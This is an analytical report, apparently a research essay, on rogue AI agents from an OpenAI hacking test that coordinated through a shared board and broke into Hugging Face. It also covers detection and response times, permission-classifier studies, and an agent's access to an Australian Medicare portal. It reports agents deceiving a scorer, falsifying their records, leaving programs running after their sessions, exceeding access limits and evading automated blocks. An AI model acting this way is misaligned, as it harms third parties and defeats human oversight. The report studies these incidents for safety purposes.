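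The agents were taking a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. Each had to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a program using one specified flaw. The test's creators estimate that this is impossible for 30% to 40% of the programs, so many agents were unknowingly given a task they couldn't complete. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with large enough budgets to run for days. About 95% of those involved in the attack were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent, and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

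The agents noticed traces of one another in a shared store of software packages. Late on 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a message there asking for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted almost 1,200 messages.

OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among the hardest 22%, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI had trained its agents to talk to one another in some settings, which may have made using the board seem natural.

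Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without solving it. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check their records to see how they got the answer. OpenAI was not running any such check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had. Instead, they spent most of the next three days trying to deceive the scorer.

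### The successor and its assignments

About ten hours after the first message, an agent with the same task as the founder and a much larger remaining budget arrived on the board. The founder chose to hand over its work and sent a file of findings and unfinished projects. In its reasoning, the newcomer called the founder its predecessor, and it checked the file to see what it no longer needed to do.

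The successor soon started delegating, and sent hundreds of assignments over the following days. Its share of all assignments on the board fell from about a fifth at first to about a twentieth by 11 July, as other coordinators became more active. Agents that took on its assignments often passed parts of them to others. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to the successor.

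Most of this work aimed to make cheating look legitimate by altering the programs under test, falsifying agents' own records or interfering with the scorer. In one project, work continued after individual agents' runs had ended. Agents wanted to know how the scorer worked, but it ran only after an agent had submitted its answer and shut down. On 9 July one agent proposed leaving behind a small program that would report to the board after the agent's run was over. Several agents with little time left tried this, and a few reports came back.

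Interest faded until the successor revived the idea and put a series of agents in charge of it. Those agents recruited others that had almost run out of budget. Early on 11 July, after many failed attempts and with help from about half a dozen agents, one recruit's program reported the beginning of the command that started the scorer. This was a small result for two days of work, but no single agent could have obtained it, because an agent had to finish before there was anything to learn.

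The recruits risked failing their own tasks, and some did fail. In a related project, one agent volunteered for an experiment that shut it down permanently, and the others warned everyone not to repeat it. Recruiters also pressured agents that hesitated. One agent with a very large remaining budget reasoned that ending its run would help the group but forfeit its own chance of success. It already expected the scorer to reject it, and the others persuaded it to go ahead.

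Wijk and colleagues found many agents that freely shared discoveries with no apparent benefit to their own task, and did not notice any that took from the group without giving back. This matters for chaining because a project made of hand-offs fails if each agent spends its last hours improving its own score.

### Why hundreds of agents joined the attack

The attempt to understand the scorer led to the attack. On 9 July the founder noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that might contain useful information and asked the board for a password. The next morning another agent found two working credentials exposed on the internet. Early on 11 July the same agent found a way to get files from Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of agents abandoned other projects to join in. By that afternoon, about 60% of the board's messages and files concerned the attack.

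More than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board quickly joined the attack, and several became coordinators who assigned parts of it to others. Wijk and colleagues had AI systems classify the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 mentioned getting information about the scorer or access to it, 89 mentioned finding solutions or other agents' records, and 21 mentioned helping the group. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely.

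Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face went beyond their instructions, but this rarely stopped them. One refused to take part. In another case, an agent asked the board whether it could email a researcher for access to a dataset, and a second agent vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person. No agent in the records tried to alert a human, and only three to six considered it.

The group developed rules for working together. An agent could claim a task, veto a plan or ask others to hold off. When the main board became too crowded, some agents created personal mailboxes, and others copied the idea. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages with cryptographic keys. A later group of agents that found the board after 13 July also signed their messages, so the practice outlasted the agents that started it.

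At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, probably because an outside process ended their runs. They included all eleven agents that the investigators identified as the most important coordinators of the attack. Activity had dropped sharply by the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

### How good the coordination was

Wijk and colleagues believe the agents together reached some milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone, but they ran no experiment to test this. They also say it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them, because the agents never found what they were looking for, a general way to deceive the scorer.

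Some of the coordination was bad. One agent proposed a risky action, gave the others about 40 seconds to object and went ahead when nobody did. Another ignored a request to hold off and overwrote work that somebody else was relying on. Several agents used two or three examples to predict when their systems would next restart, persuaded others to change their plans and were wrong. Greenblatt, who did most of the analysis of the agents' records, judged in a post on X that the agents were in general not much more capable than humans, though they may have been somewhat superhuman at a few narrow skills.

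The investigators' own picture is incomplete in several ways:

- They had about 1,300 agents' records, which they believe cover a little over 90% of the activity on the board between 7 and 13 July. What agents did in OpenAI's systems after that was outside the agreed scope.
- At least 7% of those records contained falsified entries. All the examples the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but a better falsification would have been harder to find.
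- OpenAI could redact confidential information, including the size of agents' budgets, although the investigators say that they have flagged any important redactions.
- They had six days at OpenAI and could not read most of the material, so they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These copies made mistakes and may have exaggerated how impressive and well organised the agents were.

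Greenblatt adds that they learned about the successor and the overall structure of the projects only on their third visit. The counts of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than any account of who directed whom. The falsified records and the reliance on GPT-5.6 Sol could bias the story in either direction.

### Strategy, secrecy and opponents

Three parts of a catastrophic project seem hardest to divide into short episodes: choosing and revising the strategy, keeping the project secret, and adapting when people fight back. The July attack provides evidence about all three because nobody had planned the organisation in advance.

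The founder's hand-off suggests that agents can pass on strategy, but it was an easy one. The founder was still running and could answer questions, both agents had the same task, and they were probably copies of the same model. Wijk and colleagues noticed that agents often understood very terse messages immediately, perhaps because similar models working on similar tasks already shared most of the context. Copies of a model may therefore lose less information at each hand-off than people do.

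But the founder also passed on the false belief about the scorer, and the successor based most of its plans on it. Hundreds of agents then worked on the wrong problem for days. Nobody noticed the mistake, and dividing the work among more agents did not correct it. A single agent might have made the same mistake, but it would have wasted far less effort.

It is also unclear whether the group could have managed without its long-running coordinators. The attack faded after all eleven stopped, as we would expect if coordination is hard to split among short-lived agents. But many ordinary participants stopped at the same time, and the attack had not produced the information they wanted, so either could explain the decline. The incident shows that agents can pass work to one another, but many of them ran for days, so it can't show that agents limited to an hour or two each could have done the same.

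Secrecy gets harder as a project grows. If each agent had a 0.1% chance of exposing the project, ten agents would expose it about 1% of the time and 1,200 agents about 70% of the time. OpenAI did not notice the attack while it was under way, even though the agents left their plans on a board that OpenAI could read. The agents often tried to get past automated security checks, but they rarely seemed concerned about hiding from people. That they went unnoticed is evidence of weak monitoring, but very weak evidence about whether a large group could hide from people who were looking for it.

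There is even less evidence about how agents respond to opponents. While the attack was growing, the agents looked for ways round automated obstacles, such as a system that blocked them as bots. When Hugging Face's staff cut off their access, the few agents whose reasoning the investigators quote did not seem to realise that people had acted against them. One noted that its token had expired, another guessed that the service was overloaded, and both decided to wait. The coordinators had already stopped by then, so we don't know how the whole group would have responded if Hugging Face had locked it out on the afternoon of 11 July.

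## Can people and institutions respond in time

Hugging Face locked out the last of OpenAI's agents on 13 July 2026, about two days after they got into its systems. That is too slow to save a database that an agent can delete in nine seconds, but it would be quick enough to stop a plan that needed months inside the company. How well a response protects people therefore depends on how long the harmful act takes as well as on how fast people respond.

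The response window is the time from an agent's first harmful action until people or automatic safeguards stop it. It has three parts:

response window = detection time + decision time + containment time

Detection time lasts until a person notices something wrong or a program flags it. Decision time is how long people take to work out what is happening and choose what to do. Containment time is how long it takes to carry out that choice, for example by cancelling credentials or switching the agent off.

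A long time horizon adds danger only when the harmful act takes a long time and people take even longer to respond. Suppose a company needs an hour to stop an agent that is wiping its records. If the wipe takes ten minutes, the agent will finish before the company can stop it, and being able to work for a month would not increase the harm from that act. If the wipe takes a week, the company will stop the agent after an hour, even if the agent could work for a month.

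### Checking an action before it happens

When an act takes seconds, nobody can respond once it has started, so any check has to come first. Coding agents provide such a check by asking the user for permission. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests, slightly above the company's earlier figure of 93%. Most requests are harmless, so that rate doesn't prove carelessness.

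Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Claude Code's automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

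Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands (89.6%), only six more than the classifier alone. The other 110 would have got past both.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results as it made the classifier the default, so it stood to benefit if people did badly. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where deleting a database would have had no consequences for them, and they might check more carefully when working on their own company's systems. Willison (2026) accepts that the classifier is better than constant requests, but notes that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims.

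The independent evidence is much less favorable. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, from April 2026, describes a stress test in which the user's aim was clear but the target, the risk or the possible extent of the damage was not. Across 253 actions that changed something, Claude Code's system let through 81% of those it should have stopped. More than a third of the actions were edits to files inside the project, which the classifier did not review. Among the 160 it reviewed, it let through 70% of those it should have stopped and blocked 32% of the acceptable ones. The test may not reflect improvements that Anthropic described in August.

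The two results are compatible, because clearly dangerous commands are probably easier to catch. The accidents at PocketOS and SaaStr came from commands that would have been fine on a test system, so an owner worried about that kind of accident shouldn't rely on the 89% figure.

People pay attention to some approval requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. Many of those rejections probably have nothing to do with safety, and a plan may not mention a harmful command. But asking people to review a few plans may use their attention better than asking them to approve hundreds of separate actions.

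### How fast intruders move and how long they stay

An intruder from outside usually needs longer, which gives defenders some time to respond. CrowdStrike (2026) measures "breakout time", how long a criminal takes to get from the first computer to others. The average was 29 minutes in 2025, which CrowdStrike calls a 65% increase in speed, so it was probably about 48 minutes the year before. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds. In one intrusion, the thieves began copying data out within four minutes.

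Security teams have long aimed to detect an intrusion in one minute, investigate it in ten and repair the damage in sixty, according to Hacklido's *The 29-Minute Breakout* (2026). A team that met all three targets, one after another, would finish after 71 minutes, which is 42 minutes after the average criminal starts spreading through the network.

Most organisations take far longer to respond, mainly because they don't notice the intrusion. In the cases that the security firm Mandiant investigated in 2025, intruders went unnoticed for a median of 14 days, up from 11 (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). For spies, and for North Koreans who had got themselves hired as IT workers, the median was 122 days, and some intruders stayed for nearly 400. Organisations found the first evidence themselves in only 52% of cases. Many keep activity records for only 90 days, so when they discover a longer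 intrusion they can no longer see how it began.

Both companies sell protection against intruders. Their figures also leave out intrusions that nobody has found, so the true delays could be longer.

Some criminals specialise in breaking in and then pass the access to another group. Mandiant found that the median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The fall is less alarming than it sounds, because only 9% of the investigations involved a hand-off, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The first group also now often installs the second group's tools while breaking in, so the fall reflects better preparation more than faster work.

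How much a slow defender helps an agent depends on how long the agent has to stay hidden. An agent working at four times human speed would need to run continuously for about three weeks to do 2,000 hours of human work. The table shows the agent's chance of finishing before anyone notices, assuming for simplicity that detection is equally likely in every hour.

| Median time to detection | Half-hour act | One-day act | Three-week project |
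|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 71% | 1 in 17 million | Practically none |
| One day | 99% | 50% | 1 in 2 million |
| 14 days | 99.9% | 95% | 35% |
| 122 days | Over 99.9% | 99% | 89% |

Fast detection is very effective against a long project but does little to stop an act that takes half an hour. At the detection speeds Mandiant measured, though, even the three-week project would often finish unnoticed. To catch a slow-moving agent reliably, people would therefore need much better detection than most organisations seem to have.

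The table probably overestimates how long an agent would go undetected. Spies mostly read files, which attracts little attention, while an agent that moves money or breaks things gives people more reason to look. A fast agent also leaves more records per day. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports more than 17,000 recorded events in the attack on its systems, and the company noticed that intrusion within two days.

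### From the first warning to the last shutdown at OpenAI

A full set of dates is available for the response to the rogue agents in the Hugging Face attack, mostly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees agents using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about agents in a hacking test, and staff decide not to stop the run |
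| 5 July | After an outage, a second alert leads OpenAI to take the affected system offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July | The activity that leads to the attack begins |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents are inside Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected its data |
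| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack, tells Hugging Face and stops the tests |
| 23 to 29 July | OpenAI shuts down the family of models mainly responsible |

The alert on 27 June came fairly quickly, a day after agents had taken control of a system inside OpenAI, but the staff on call misjudged it. They traced the activity to a hacking test and advised that the run could continue, perhaps because hacking was what the agents were supposed to be doing. OpenAI took the system offline eight days later. It concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted it to act sooner. Stopping the June run might not have prevented the July attack, which began in later tests.

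OpenAI discovered its own role nine days after the agents got into Hugging Face. Hugging Face had ended the attack a week earlier by locking the agents out, so OpenAI's response did not help stop it.

Accounts differ on how soon Hugging Face noticed the attack. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which would mean it detected the attack on Saturday 11 July. Hugging Face's statement of Thursday 16 July says the detection came "earlier this week". The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend delayed its response.

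A victim can lock agents out of its own systems, but only the agents' operator can switch them off. OpenAI's agents kept running after 13 July. On 19 July, agents built on a different internal model regained administrator access inside OpenAI using material that earlier agents had left behind. Stopping one group of agents had therefore not been enough to contain the incident.

The attack on Hugging Face also shows why detection and attribution can take different lengths of time. Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous system had attacked it but not which model was involved, and it suspected an outside attacker. OpenAI found credentials in the agents' stored files that matched ones Hugging Face had already replaced. If the agents had hidden their activity better, OpenAI might have needed much longer to connect them to the attack.

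### The Medicare portal

Australia's government learned of another OpenAI incident much later. In June 2026 an agent researching public medical spending got around access controls on a website that publishes statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal* reports that the agent opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server.

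OpenAI learned of the Medicare breach in August, during a wider review after the Hugging Face attack. It told the Australian government on 10 September, and the agency responsible for Medicare payments reported it to the national cybersecurity centre five days later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made it public on 23 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that officials' emails and texts show delays within the government as well.

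More than ten weeks passed between an OpenAI agent's access to an Australian government health portal and the first warning to the government. OpenAI took at least a month to detect the access, and the warning came between ten days and almost six weeks after that. The government's own systems did not detect the access, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that investigators will look into why.

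The damage seems to have been slight. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes Albanese saying much the same about personal information. This was because the portal held mostly spending statistics, not because anyone acted quickly. An agent that had got into a payment system instead would have had the same ten weeks to act.

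### Laws that take months or years

Laws passed in advance can shorten the time an agent has to act before people respond, though they can't stop an attack already under way. A deadline for reporting breaches might have cut the delay between OpenAI's discovery in August and its message to Australia, but it would not have helped in the weeks before OpenAI knew.

Lawmaking is slow compared with the technology. Enforcement of New York's RAISE Act begins nine months after the governor signed the amended text. If time horizons double every four months, they will grow almost fivefold in that time. The Financial Stability Board took only about four months to finalize its draft advice on AI, but that advice is voluntary. Even a binding rule works only if people follow it, as Knight Capital's unconnected trading limit showed.

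In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra says that focusing only on securing test environments is a "losing battle" because agents will be much more capable in six months. She wants shared, uniformly enforced rules and training that leaves models with no motive to cheat. Six months is shorter than the wait built into New York's law, so legislators who write rules for particular abilities will probably be too late.

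Rules that tie duties to harm or access go out of date more slowly. For example, a requirement to give each agent its own identity would make sense whether a model's time horizon was one hour or one year. Slow institutions are also less of a problem when a danger builds up over many years, as gradual disempowerment would.

### Defences that run at machine speed

Defenders can use automation too. Stock exchanges halt trading automatically within seconds, and Hugging Face noticed the July attack with the help of language models that sort through security alerts. Its staff then used other AI agents to go through the records in hours instead of the usual days.

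For that analysis, Hugging Face first tried models from commercial providers, but their safety filters blocked the work because the records were full of real attack material. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers. Defenders who have not prepared such a model could lose time when they need to respond quickly.

OpenAI also had automatic safeguards that might have prevented the attack, but had left them off to measure what the models could do. Its review system, when later run on records from the incident, flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions. In a separate test, the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for its public products made models more than 100 times less likely to attack the systems around them. These results are OpenAI's own and came after the event, but they suggest that ordinary users' agents are less dangerous than the July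 agents were, and that tests run without safeguards need separate protection.

Automation helps most with detection. Many organisations leave the decision about how to respond to a person, as OpenAI did on 27 June, and that person may be asleep or may misjudge the alert. Automating the decision removes the delay but adds mistakes. Anthropic's classifier blocks 0.4% of ordinary actions, so if every block shut the agent down, there would be 4,000 mistaken shutdowns per million ordinary actions. That may be tolerable for agents that write code, but not for one that balances a power grid, where an abrupt stop could cause the harm the owner was trying to prevent.

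### Shutdown, backups and harm that lasts

Switching an agent off prevents further damage but does not undo what it has done, just as withdrawing CrowdStrike's faulty file did not repair the computers that had already crashed.

Shutting down AI models can also take days. OpenAI identified its agents on 20 July and reported three days later that it had shut down the whole family of models. On 29 July it found and stopped one more version that had seen little use. OpenAI owned the models and the computers, and it had mobilised the entire company. Copies running on other people's computers would be much harder to find.

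Backups work well against accidents, as PocketOS discovered, but are less dependable against an attacker. Kutscher reports that ransomware criminals now deliberately target backups so that victims must pay or rebuild. He advises keeping backups outside the company's main account system, in storage that nobody can alter. An agent with administrator rights over everything else could not then destroy them, however quickly it acted.

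Some harms can't be undone. Nobody can make stolen files secret again, and restoring a hospital's computers doesn't help a patient who died while they were down. The only useful safeguards against these harms are those that act beforehand, such as narrow permissions and a check on each dangerous command.

Repair time can matter more than response time. If an agent switched off the heating in 2 million homes, the company might stop it within a minute but still need weeks to visit every house. Stopping it within a second would not help those households. The company would do better to design controllers that it could restart remotely.

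An agent trying to kill 100 million people would probably have to keep blocking repairs for weeks, so even a response that took several days could be fast enough to stop it.
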